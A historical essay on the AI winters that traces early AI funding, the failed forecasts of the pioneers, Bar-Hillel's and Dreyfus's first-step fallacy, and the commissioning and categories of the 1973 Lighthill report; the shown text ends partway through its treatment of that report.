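# The AI winters, the Lighthill report and the Alvey Programme, and their lessons for forecasting AI

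## What an AI winter is and who paid for AI research

An AI winter is a period in which funding for and interest in artificial intelligence (AI) research fall sharply after the research fails to meet expectations. Popular accounts usually count two, the first from about 1974 to 1980 and the second from about 1987 into the 1990s, though historians dispute whether the first deserves the name. Britain had a part in both. In 1973 the Science Research Council (SRC), the public body that funded university science, published a hostile review of AI by the mathematician Sir James Lighthill, and British support for the field shrank. Ten years later the government returned to funding AI through the Alvey Programme, a joint effort of ministries, companies and universities. It then chose not to renew the programme.

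Under this definition, a fall in spending counts as a winter only if disappointment caused it, but governments also cut research budgets for reasons unrelated to results. Some writers leave out the cause. An essay in Technology's Stories, for example, describes a winter simply as "a period of decline, pessimism, and low funding". The end of a winter is just as hard to date, because it depends on what one counts. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, has written columns on AI's past for Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main American computing society. In one, he dates the full recovery of conference attendance to as late as the early 2010s. In another, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, he treats the two decades after the late 1980s as a single slump.

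### Where the phrase came from

AI researchers were already using the phrase "AI winter" by the summer of 1984. In *AAAI 84 schedule*, sent in late June, Allen (1984) forwarded the programme for the coming meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) to an electronic mailing list. The last panel was titled "The 'Dark Ages' of AI", and the organisers wrote that many researchers were "starting to talk about a coming 'AI winter'", when money for both basic and applied research would dry up.

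The panel met in Austin, Texas, on 10 August, and the association's magazine printed the discussion a year later as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). The chair, Drew McDermott of Yale, described a worst case that he did not think likely. Within five years, the big new AI programme of the US defence research agency DARPA would have collapsed because its self-driving vehicles did not work. Japan's government would have given up on its much-feared Fifth Generation computer project. Every start-up would have failed, the large companies would have lost interest, and researchers would be hurriedly renaming their projects because nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. McDermott said some people called this the "AI Winter", a term modelled on "nuclear winter", the global cooling that some scientists then expected from the soot of a nuclear war.

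Later accounts of this episode differ somewhat from the transcript. The encyclopedia entry *AI Winter* (2021) credits the phrase to Marvin Minsky of MIT and Roger Schank of Yale. Following Daniel Crevier, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, it describes a domino effect in which cynicism among AI researchers spreads to the press and then to funders, and serious research stops. Minsky was not on the panel, and Schank, who was, told the audience that the press was "completely and utterly irrelevant".

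Schank feared that a winter would start in big business. Companies such as Schlumberger, Xerox and Texas Instruments were setting up AI groups, often with staff whose only training was having read a book on the subject. These groups would produce less than their employers expected. The companies' presidents would then complain about the wasted millions to people around the Secretary of Defense, bypassing the agency that ran the research. On this account, the early signs of a winter would appear in corporate AI departments, rather than in the newspapers as on the domino account.

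John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University doubted the last link in either chain. He had built one of the few expert systems in regular commercial use; these programs apply hand-written rules, taken from specialists, to a narrow field. Customers, he said, might be too optimistic about what tasks AI could do, how much training its builders needed, how often projects would succeed, and how often a finished system would make mistakes. In each case, he argued, the disappointed customer would end up better informed and carry on. Someone in the audience objected that the companies spending the most did have high hopes. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected government money to hold up, and B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University thought an "AI dusk" more likely than a winter. So when the term began, most of the people discussing an AI winter did not expect one. By Haigh's account, one had happened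 by the end of the decade, much as Drew McDermott had described.

### Symbolic AI and the Logic Theorist

For most of this period, funders of AI paid for symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules. A symbol might stand for a proposition, a chess piece or a wooden block, and a programmer writes the rules for what the program may do with it. A rival approach, connectionism, trained networks of simulated neurons. It is the ancestor of today's systems, but it had less prestige early on. Four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, were AI researchers, and as Haigh notes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023), all four favoured symbolic AI: Minsky at MIT, John McCarthy at Stanford, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon at Carnegie Mellon. As late as 1983, a leading textbook had only two sentences on neural networks.

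The Logic Theorist, which many people regard as the first AI program, is a fair example of the symbolic approach. The National Academies' memoir *Allen Newell* dates its conception to December 1955. When term resumed in January, Simon told a class that he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine" over Christmas. According to Shrager's *Executable Archaeology* (2026), the 1956 version was a specification on paper, and its inventors tested parts of it by having family members and students play the components. The program was still not running on a computer that summer, when researchers met at Dartmouth College for the workshop that gave the field its name. Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw got proofs from a computer only in late 1956 and early 1957, and their paper *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957) came out that February.

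The program was designed to prove theorems in propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". The theorems came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program started with a formula to prove and a few axioms and definitions. It could substitute an expression for a variable throughout an axiom, or replace part of a formula with something equivalent by definition. It could also work backwards. If the goal was B and it already had "A implies B", it could try to prove A.

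One of its shortest proofs shows the first two moves. The goal is (P → ¬P) → ¬P, or "if P implies its own negation, then P is false".

1. Take the axiom (A ∨ A) → A: if "A or A" holds, A holds.
2. Substitute ¬P for A throughout. This gives (¬P ∨ ¬P) → ¬P.
3. By definition, "X implies Y" is shorthand for "not-X or Y", so ¬P ∨ ¬P can be rewritten as P → ¬P. The formula is now the goal.

Finding such a path is harder than checking it, because at each step the program could make many substitutions and most lead nowhere. The Logic Theorist therefore relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten a search but usually don't guarantee the best answer, or any answer. In the 1957 runs it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the relevant chapter, and for one of them it found a shorter proof than Whitehead and Russell had printed. Russell was delighted when Simon showed it to him.

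Shrager got a 1963 version of the code running again and tried it on 23 theorems, with a cap of 20,000 interpreter steps for each. It proved 16, in line with what is known of the original. The seven it failed to prove included the law that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The proof above took 5,579 steps, and the whole run takes a few seconds on a laptop. The program was a real achievement, but in a very small domain. All the logic that Shrager supplied at the start fits in nine lines, five axioms and four definitions.

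### Who paid

A run like Shrager's would probably have taken hours on the computer that Newell and Simon used, the JOHNNIAC. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation set up to support the US Air Force, had built it around 1953. It weighed two and a half tons and had 5,000 vacuum tubes and 1,024 words of memory. The Computer History Museum's *JOHNNIAC CPU* puts its cost at $470,000. Newell and Simon could use it, and could get Shaw's help fitting their program into its memory, because RAND employed them both.

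The US military paid for most early AI work. The Rockefeller Foundation funded the Dartmouth workshop, but a lasting research programme needed far more money than a foundation's summer grant. The Air Force and the Office of Naval Research supported Minsky's early work at MIT, and the Navy paid for the laboratory where Frank Rosenblatt built the best-known early neural networks, the perceptrons. Military funding was common in research at the time. Haigh points out that military agencies supplied about 80% of all federal research and development money in the 1950s, and that the sums for AI were small compared with those for projects such as the computerised air-defence network SAGE.

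In the 1960s the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in the 1970s) became the dominant funder of AI research, reportedly spending more on it than the rest of the world put together. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, and by the 1970s Carnegie Mellon was also receiving large sums. The civilian National Science Foundation mattered much less. It helped universities buy computers but made few grants for computing research.

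ARPA funded well-connected groups without formal competitive review, and the groups did not have to promise any specific product. Philip Agre, who trained in AI at MIT, wrote that if the field served the military, it had "a wildly indulgent master". J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of ARPA's computing office, had earlier been on the MIT faculty. He sent MIT a great deal of money, later rejoined its faculty to run Project MAC, the ARPA-funded project that had absorbed Minsky's group, and then returned to ARPA for a second term. Haigh finds this "a little too cozy by modern standards", but he calls the results spectacular, since the same office, funding research in the same way, produced computer graphics, timesharing (many users sharing one machine) and the beginnings of the Internet.

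Such lenient funding is insecure. A laboratory with no agreed targets cannot miss them, but it also cannot show a sceptical new official that it has met any. Its income depends on a few people in one office trusting a few people at a university, and the people on either side can change.

Britain had no equivalent of ARPA, and its AI researchers relied mainly on the SRC (later the Science and Engineering Research Council, or SERC), a civilian council that funded AI from the same budget as physics, chemistry and astronomy. The main centre was Edinburgh, where Donald Michie ran the country's most important AI laboratory. British AI was thus even more concentrated than American AI. If the council lost faith in Edinburgh, Britain had no other funder of comparable size, and no second centre comparable to Stanford to continue the work.

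### Why there were so few funders

This dependence arose partly because machines were expensive and early work was concentrated in a few laboratories that already had connections in government. Haigh thinks the main reason was that AI produced hardly any technology with clear commercial potential in its first few decades, so a wider range of sponsors had no reason to fund it. Forecasts from the same years about graphics, databases and communication between computers also ran ahead of the technology, but were eventually met and surpassed. Databases had paying customers while they improved, whereas AI's leaders had to keep persuading a few rich sponsors that a spectacular success was close, which gave them a constant reason to promise a lot.

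Machine translation was the first part of the field to suffer from depending on a few funders. American military and intelligence agencies had funded it generously because they hoped to read Russian documents by computer. In 1966 ALPAC, a panel of experts advising the CIA, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense, published a damning report on its progress, and American funding dried up. The panel's sponsors were also the agencies paying for the research, and researchers had hardly any other sources of money.

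The same concentration also affects the historical record. The people in the large ARPA laboratories gave the keynote lectures and wrote the memoirs, so a bad year at MIT or Stanford could be remembered as a bad year for AI everywhere.

| Date | Event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Dartmouth workshop | Researchers meet for a summer at the Rockefeller Foundation's expense and take up the name "artificial intelligence" |
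| 1966 | ALPAC report | An American panel finds against machine translation, and US funding for it dries up |
| 1972–73 | Lighthill report | Lighthill writes his review for the SRC in 1972, and the council publishes it in 1973 |
| 1983 | Alvey launch | The British government starts a national programme in advanced computing, with AI as one part |
| Late 1980s | Collapse of the AI boom | The market for expert systems fails, and DARPA scales back its AI programme |

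The government launched Alvey in 1983, when enthusiasm for AI was still rising, and its projects ran until about 1990. People sometimes date the programme to 1987–89, as if it belonged wholly to the second winter, but it was winding down in those years.

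## The first-step fallacy and the early predictions of general intelligence

The first-step fallacy is the mistake of treating success on an easy version of a problem as the first step on a continuous path to solving the hard one. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation, accused researchers in that field of it around 1960, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus extended the criticism to all of symbolic AI. They had plenty to criticize, because several of the field's leaders had published forecasts with dates.

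### What the pioneers predicted

In November 1957, nine months after the Logic Theorist's results came out, Herbert Simon gave a talk on the future of such programs. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and that create". Simon expected them to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind in a "visible future", and he made four predictions for the next ten years. He and Newell published the talk in 1958, so the deadline was 1967 or 1968, depending on whether the ten years are counted from the talk or its publication.

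| Prediction | At the deadline | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | The best programs could beat some amateurs | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | None had | A program settled an open problem in algebra in 1996, and AI systems have proved important theorems in the 2020s |
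| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed success | Hard to score, since Simon named no critics and no test |
| Most theories in psychology will be programs, or statements about programs | Most were not | Computer models are common, but most theories still take other forms |

The chess forecast is the easiest to score. IBM's Deep Blue won its match against Kasparov thirty years after the deadline, and American Heritage recalls that most people then took the result to show only that chess could be reduced to a mass of calculation. In the 1950s it would have meant much more. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making foundation that reviewed old AI forecasts, cites an account by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck that the first AI researchers believed whoever got to the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human thought.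 On that view, even a program that played chess badly was a first step towards reproducing the rest of human thought.

Newell, Shaw and Simon made the inference explicit in 1958. They had written a chess program, not yet fully debugged, and they repeated the forecasts about theorems and music based on what they had learned from logic and chess. They wrote that "only moderate extrapolation is required from the capacities of programs already in existence" to get the extra problem-solving power needed. In October 1960 their chess program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

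Herbert Gelernter's geometry program seemed to come close to fulfilling the theorem forecast when it proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal without drawing any extra lines. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby wrote that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had failed to notice this proof, but Dreyfus found it credited to Pappus, around AD 300. In 1960 Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but by 1963 no machine had done so.

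Simon's best-known forecast is that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of doing any work a man can do. Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, takes it from a book Simon published in 1965, and most later writers give that date. But the book reprints material from 1960, so the forecast's deadline may have been 1980 rather than 1985, and it failed by either date.

On the second page of his 1967 textbook *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines*, as quoted by Dreyfus, Marvin Minsky predicted that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Some retellings make the forecast stronger. Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, says Minsky predicted that AI could reach all its important goals within a generation. The original allowed for a few exceptions,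 but if a generation is 25 or 30 years, the forecast period ended in the 1990s with most of the work still undone.

A November 1970 article in *Life* magazine carried a more sensational forecast, that a machine would have average human intelligence within a few years. Popular histories often attribute it to Minsky, but Dreyfus, writing soon afterwards, credited it to several distinguished computer scientists and gave the range as three to fifteen years. The sentence in Minsky's own textbook is much better evidence of what he believed.

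Not every pioneer remembered being so sure. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Open Philanthropy cites, John McCarthy started Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. But McCarthy (1986), replying to Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, wrote that he had always thought AI would probably be a hard scientific problem, because his own programme for giving computers common sense had looked difficult when he proposed it in 1958. Both accounts date from more than twenty years after 1963, so neither settles what he expected then.

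### Bar-Hillel and the box in the pen

Machine translation was the first part of AI in which an insider argued that early progress had been misleading. Bar-Hillel (1959) made the case in a report for the US Office of Naval Research, and *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) brought it to a wider public. By "fully automatic high quality translation" he meant output as good as a qualified translator's, with no human correcting it.

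Bar-Hillel's example came from a children's story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." Suppose "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure for small children. An English reader picks the enclosure without noticing the ambiguity. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program would enable a computer to do the same.

The reader picks the right meaning by knowing roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, which the story never mentions. This was a problem for the standard proposal of the time. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had done much to start the field, suggested that a machine could determine a word's meaning by looking at enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel answered that this works for intelligent readers because they bring their knowledge with them, but that a machine could process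 the whole book and still have no information about the size of a box. Neighbouring words can even mislead. A program that chooses the writing tool whenever "inkstand" is nearby will interpret "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but misinterpret "The inkstand was in the pen".

Bar-Hillel's colleagues first asked why they could not simply give the machine the knowledge. He called this "utterly chimerical", because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, and storing facts would still not be enough. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer these facts when needed rather than storing them, and Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for making a machine draw the inferences a person would draw in the same circumstances.

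Margaret Masterman, who ran a language research group in Cambridge, wrote a rebuttal within months. Masterman (1959) objected, among other things, that English speakers do not understand the test sentence anyway. That is a fair criticism of the example, since many people have to think for a moment about "pen", but the general point still holds because many other sentences depend on facts that nobody bothers to write down.

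Bar-Hillel also explained why good researchers had misjudged how far they had come. A Russian sentence of twenty words, many of them ambiguous, can have tens of thousands of possible English versions when the options for each word are multiplied together. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three options each, 81 versions remain (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). The program has eliminated well over 99% of the versions, so the job looks almost finished, but the four remaining words are the ones that the available methods could not settle. Bar-Hillel called this mistake the "80% fallacy", a name he borrowed from earlier writers on translation. He argued that the last 20% of the work would take many times the effort spent on the first 80%, rather than a quarter of it, and that a few per cent would never be achieved.

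Bar-Hillel wanted researchers to build partly automatic systems with a human editor at the end, not to abandon machine translation. He complained that they and their sponsors were passing up something useful while they waited for something perfect. Thirty-five years later Macklovitch (1996), a veteran of the field, titled a paper *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*. Bar-Hillel's argument did very well as a forecast for the "foreseeable future", but its claim about "imaginable" programs has held up badly. Current language models translate the box sentence correctly because they have learned, from enormous quantities of text, much of the knowledge that he thought nobody could supply.

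### Dreyfus and the name of the fallacy

Dreyfus was teaching philosophy at MIT in the early 1960s when his students told him that AI researchers there were making his subject obsolete. His brother Stuart worked at RAND, and Brey recounts that Dreyfus got a job there through him, assessing the work of Newell and Simon. Newell and Simon objected strongly to what he wrote, but RAND released it in December 1965.

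The paper reviewed game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In the first three, Dreyfus found that quick success on simple tasks was followed by large expectations and then very little progress. Pattern recognition had never had the quick success. He noted that Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, the editors of the field's main anthology, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus objected that, by this definition, a man who climbs a tree is making progress toward the moon.

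The first-step fallacy is Bar-Hillel's idea, but Dreyfus may well have coined the familiar name, whose origin is less clear than later accounts suggest. Bar-Hillel stated the idea in 1966, in a critique of a meeting of the computing society's AI group. He said many people in AI believe that once a computer can do a thing at all, only technical work remains before it does the thing well. He argued that the step from nothing to a little "is very much smaller than the next step". In his 1972 book, Dreyfus credits Bar-Hillel with the phrase "fallacy of the successful first step" without giving a source, and a few pages later uses the shorter "first-step fallacy" himself. *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007) attributes the short name to Bar-Hillel as well. The moon joke's attribution also changed. It had none in 1965, but in 2007 Dreyfus credited it to his brother, and the man in the tree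 had become a monkey.

His best example in 1972 was STUDENT, a program by Daniel Bobrow of MIT that solved algebra problems stated in English. It cut sentences into pieces at words such as "times", "of" and "equals", labelled the pieces as unknowns, and tried to set up equations it could solve. If that failed, it cut the sentences differently. Bobrow said he picked algebra because a restricted subject made many of the problems much simpler and equations were a known good way to store the information. Minsky added that the algebra kept the ambiguity of ordinary language more or less under control. But because STUDENT treated "times" as an operator, it read "the number of times I went to the movies" as "the number of" multiplied by "I went to the movies".

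Bobrow put "understands" in quotation marks when describing STUDENT, while Minsky left them out when he described the program in *Scientific American*. But even Bobrow ended his thesis abstract by calling STUDENT a first step toward communicating with computers in natural language, and said that further work on its theory should produce much more sophisticated systems. Dreyfus reported that, five years later, nobody had produced one. The algebra removed what made language hard, so a program that relied on it offered little evidence about language outside algebra problems.

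Bar-Hillel accused researchers of underestimating the distance still to go. Dreyfus thought this criticism was too generous, because calling something a first step requires a reason to think that more steps of the same kind would reach the goal, and the work might be leading away from it. He was still making this case in 2012, against people who expected machines to make them immortal, and said that climbing a hill gives no assurance of reaching the sky.

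### The argument and its weak premise

Put as an argument, the reasoning behind the forecasts goes roughly like this:

1. A program has solved an easy version of a problem.
2. The hard version differs only in degree: it calls for more facts, more speed or more rules of the kind the program already has.
3. Each further stretch of the path will cost about as much as the stretches already covered.
4. So more of the same work will solve the hard version before long.

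Premise 1 was usually true. The first problem is premise 2, which the researchers assumed without testing. In 1966, for instance, Minsky attributed the limited intelligence of programs partly to shortages of people, time and computer memory, which presupposes that more of these would have been enough. The New York Review of Books, reviewing the 1972 book, said the whole enterprise rested on the same principle, that going from simple to complex is just going from less to more. Dreyfus's complaint applies mostly to premise 2, and Bar-Hillel's to premise 3.

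The difference matters to forecasters because the goal arrives late if only premise 3 fails, but requires another method if premise 2 fails. In chess, only premise 3 failed. Programs that searched through possible moves did reach the top, thirty years behind schedule and on vastly faster machines. In translation, premise 2 failed. The systems that can now translate the sentence about the box in the pen learned from examples instead of running on a linguist's hand-written rules. Nobody could have told from the early successes alone which kind of failure to expect in either case.

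A bad argument can still have a true conclusion. If premise 2 has no support, the early programs gave no good reason either to expect general machine intelligence or to rule it out.

### When a small success is good evidence

People often extrapolate from small trials, and they are often right to. Whether they are right in a given case depends on how likely the small success would have been if the method were a dead end. The following arithmetic illustrates this with made-up numbers.

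Suppose that 10% of promising methods would scale up to hard problems. Suppose also that a method that scales has a 0.95 chance of succeeding on a toy problem, while one that does not scale still has a 0.80 chance, because the toy problem is easy and the researcher picked it to suit the method. Out of 1,000 methods, 100 scale, and 95 of those pass the toy test. Of the 900 that don't scale, 720 pass as well. A method that has passed is therefore one of 815, of which 95 scale:

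P(scales | toy success) = (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.095 / 0.815 ≈ 12%

The success raised the estimate from 10% to about 12%. Three such successes would raise it only to about 16%, even if they were fully independent. A failure would have been more informative, because failing such an easy test would have lowered the estimate to under 3%.

Now make the test harder to pass by luck or by careful choice of problem, so that a method that doesn't scale succeeds only one time in ten. Then 95 good methods pass alongside 90 bad ones:

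P(scales | success) = 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.095 / 0.185 ≈ 51%

It is the same starting estimate and the same success rate for good methods, but one result now justifies even odds.

A researcher can get closer to the second case by letting somebody else choose the problems, or by running the program at several sizes and measuring how the resources it needs grow. In 1972 Dreyfus asked for such a measurement of a program by Ross Quillian, which stored the meanings of words as a network of links. He wanted to know whether the store grew in proportion to the number of words or exponentially, but nobody knew. The program held definitions of 50 or 60 words, and Minsky, who thought great intelligence might require a million facts, admitted that the field did not know how Quillian's methods would perform with a larger store.

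The history of neural networks closely fits the first calculation. In a footnote Dreyfus called enthusiasm about the future of perceptrons, Frank Rosenblatt's early neural networks, "a perfect illustration of the first step fallacy". He had a case on the evidence of the time. In June 1963 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that Rosenblatt expected to have a machine typing out any conversation it heard by that autumn. Years later, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus judged that the symbolic and neural approaches had looked equally promising in the early 1960s, that each had solved some easy problems, and that neither had given any reason to think its methods would extend to the real world. Neural methods later did extend to it, after changes to the networks and an enormous increase in computing power. Calling an inference a first-step fallacy criticizes the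 evidence but does not identify which methods will fail.

### Papert's reply, and what machines later did

Seymour Papert, who worked with Minsky at MIT, answered Dreyfus in a draft memo of January 1968, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). The memo is bad-tempered and often funny, and several of its points have held up.

Newell and Simon had published the difficulties they met in particular programs, and according to Papert, Dreyfus collected these and declared them obstacles for every possible program. But the failure of one method does not show that no method exists. This inference reverses the first-step fallacy by generalizing from a first setback instead of a first success, and it needs just as much extra support.

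Papert also objected that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny" machines of the first decade, and never asked what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Dreyfus's theory of computation, Papert wrote, "takes account of no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". This objection has held up best, because so much of AI's later progress depended on bigger computers. But Papert's own argument was also incomplete, since he offered no measurements to show which problems more capacity would solve.

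Papert was less convincing about stagnation. Dreyfus had assumed that progress means better finished products. Papert replied that the aviation pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes, while the engineers working on supersonic airliners could not have built one alone. He argued that a mature field breaks up into specialised problems, which an outsider mistakes for stagnation. This can happen, but a field that is stuck also breaks up into specialised problems, so specialisation doesn't show whether a field is progressing. Papert's more useful complaint was that Dreyfus had relied on old papers and wrote about chess as if nothing had happened since 1960.

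He had a good example in MacHack, a program that beat Dreyfus at chess while one of Dreyfus's papers was in press. By then, Dreyfus's picture of how badly machines played was out of date. But the win does not make Simon's forecast correct, because that forecast was about the world champion.

Later results count more heavily against Dreyfus. He had argued that chess players "zero in" on a promising part of the board before they count out any moves, and that programs fail wherever a game demands this. Deep Blue won mainly by counting out moves. The *New York Review* had already pointed out in the 1970s that the feeling of zeroing in may help people to solve problems, and a machine may be unable to have it, but Dreyfus had not shown that a machine needs it. Much the same is true of the playpen example and the other ordinary abilities that he and Bar-Hillel thought no digital computer could acquire.

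Dreyfus was usually careful to limit his criticism to programs that follow explicit rules. A note in his 1972 book says that a sufficiently complex neural network might, in theory, be able to learn. This qualification matters because it covers the systems that eventually did what he had doubted. But in the main text he said that researchers still pursuing such networks had produced no interesting results, and he left them out of the discussion. The book would therefore have given a reader in 1972 little help in predicting where AI would succeed.

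### Easy questions and current systems

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell renewed the charge against a newer generation of AI in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She listed four fallacies behind the field's overconfidence, the first being the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. People had described Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and the language model GPT-3 in turn as steps toward general AI. Like Dreyfus, whom she cited, Mitchell thought that common sense was the recurring obstacle to progress along this supposed continuum.

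This can be tested. If progress in AI has not been progress towards common sense, machines should do well on difficult specialised work and badly on questions that ordinary people find easy. Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen poses one of those easy questions, and current language models get it right. But the sentence has been in print for more than sixty years, so a model may have seen it in training along with the answer. Success that could come from memory alone is weak evidence of common sense, much as success on a toy problem is weak evidence that a method scales. A fairer test would use new questions and ask each one several times in slightly different words.

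It would also have to measure how often a system makes no mistakes at all. Bar-Hillel conceded that sentences like his might not appear on a whole page, or even in a whole article. But he argued that as long as they sometimes appeared, a translation service that promised human quality would still need a person to correct its output. The same is true of any system that occasionally gets easy things wrong, because its users cannot tell in advance which answers to check.

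## The Lighthill report's origins and argument, and the replies to it

Sir James Lighthill's report for the Science Research Council (SRC) sorted AI research into three categories. He found respectable but disappointing progress in two of them and concluded that the third, which was supposed to unify the field, had failed. The SRC published the report in 1973 with comments by four scientists, two of whom largely agreed with him. The main disagreement was over whether AI is a field of its own or a label for work that belongs to engineering and psychology.

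### The commission

The historian of science Jon Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's papers at University College London to trace how the report was commissioned. The commission began with a letter of 20 September 1971 from Brian Flowers, the physicist who chaired the SRC.

Lighthill was Lucasian Professor of Applied Mathematics at Cambridge and an authority on fluid flow, with a newer interest in biology. He had no background in AI. The council already had specialist committees, and by Lighthill's account its chairman wanted an outsider with experience of research that crossed mathematics, engineering and biology.

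The SRC also had a spending decision to make. Applications for AI grants were increasing, and Edinburgh was pressing for a PDP-10, the American computer that most US AI researchers used. Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, writes that Edinburgh and Sussex, the two main British centres, both wanted money for American hardware, and that the cost seems to have worried the SRC.

Lighthill read the literature, wrote to people in computing, psychology, linguistics and biology, and visited Edinburgh. He delivered the report in March 1972 and charged for thirty-nine whole days at £12.60 a day, a total of £491.40. He described it as a lay person's "highly personal view" after two months of study. He left out a summary because he thought the report would be useful only to people who read all of it.

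Lighthill's survey came out publicly about a year later, in the volume now known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). The volume, which the council called a "paper symposium", also included a long reply by Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, and shorter comments by Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, and by Christopher Longuet-Higgins and Donald Michie of Edinburgh. John McCarthy of Stanford reviewed the volume in a 1974 journal article, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*.

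The published survey omits everything Lighthill had written about particular British projects. Michie asked whether the harsh passages on robots were aimed at British laboratories. If they were, he wrote, Lighthill should have said so plainly and should have asked to see Edinburgh's robot during his visit.

Michie also complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading Americans. The report thanks about fifty people, including McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Nils Nilsson, but Michie said that Lighthill had only read their papers. Agar's evidence also suggests this, since everyone he names as having heard from Lighthill worked in Britain. Michie put the American effort at no less than twenty times the British one, so leaving the Americans out was a serious gap in a report that judged the whole field. Nilsson and ten colleagues from four institutions sent Flowers their opinion anyway, in May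 1973.

Lighthill's report gave almost no references. He had a habit of omitting them. His 1952 paper founding aeroacoustics, the study of sound produced by moving air, cited no earlier work, and an obituarist thought it had needed none. That may be fine in a paper that starts a new field, but the report judged other people's research, and the lack of references left readers with few ways to check its claims.

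### Accounts of Lighthill's motives

Agar offers two explanations of the report. One is that the SRC gave a preliminary steer to a study that looked independent. The other is that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research is tightly coupled to solving practical problems. There is plenty of evidence that he believed this. He held back the aeroacoustics paper for sixteen months to rewrite it for engine designers. He had directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's aviation laboratory, and he told applied mathematicians that a successful school needed members in close contact with the areas where people used its work. With these views, he would have needed little steering to dislike research with no application in sight.

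The principle does not fit Michie's laboratory neatly. Michie liked large projects with possible industrial uses, and he had helped launch a company to sell software for POP-2, a programming language his department developed. Agar wonders whether Lighthill was unaware of this or disregarded it.

Thomas Haigh goes further in Communications of the ACM, writing that the council commissioned Lighthill "with the specific intent of justifying the withdrawal of funding" for Michie's laboratory. Haigh cites Agar's paper in the same paragraph, but giving a reviewer a steer does not prove that the council had decided the outcome in advance. Even if Flowers had already decided against Edinburgh, a panel of the council's own computing committee recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence in 1972.

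The best support for Haigh is a letter Lighthill wrote in November 1982, which Agar quotes. Lighthill said the atmosphere his report created had allowed AI at Edinburgh to go on very well "while Michie moved to the sidelines". He was plainly pleased with this, but his satisfaction ten years later does not establish what Flowers intended in 1971.

James Fleck, in his 1982 sociological history of British AI, focused on the university instead of the council. Agar quotes him as saying that Edinburgh's AI researchers had a concentration of talent and a surfeit of publicity, and did much more research than teaching. Other departments, which had heavy teaching loads, resented them. Bushell recounts that the researchers also quarrelled among themselves after the psychologist Richard Gregory, who had been handling the routine administration, left for Bristol in 1970. They disagreed over who should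 take on that work and over access to the computer, and the university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group to a separate department. Agar suspects that Lighthill got a frank briefing from A. H. Cook, an Edinburgh professor who was about to move to Cambridge.

These accounts are partly compatible. The council had doubts about AI and asked for an opinion from Lighthill, whose principles conflicted with much of the field. He gathered part of his evidence at a university where Michie's group had enemies. Haigh's claim about the report's purpose may be true, but there is little evidence for it.

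### Categories A, B and C

Lighthill classified research by its long-term motive, and not by the techniques it used.

| Category | Motive | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A: Advanced Automation | To replace people with machines for specific purposes | Reading printed characters, recognising speech, translating, assembling products, packing containers, proving theorems, working out chemical structures |
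| B: Building Robots, the "bridge" | To mimic human abilities without doing a useful job, and so to help A and C | Chess and draughts programs, machines that coordinate a camera and a mechanical hand, programs that reason about blocks on a table |
| C: Computer-based studies of the central nervous system | To explain how people and animals perceive, remember, move and use language | Models of the cerebellum and the visual cortex, theories of memory, psychological theories of language |

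Lighthill used "robot" in an unusual sense, for any automatic device that mimics human functions without replacing people in useful work. A chess program was therefore a robot, although it had no moving parts. By the same definition, as Michie pointed out, a robot for packing parcels went into category A. The boundaries were easy to get wrong. McCarthy, for example, placed computer chess in A when he described the scheme, though Lighthill had put it in B.

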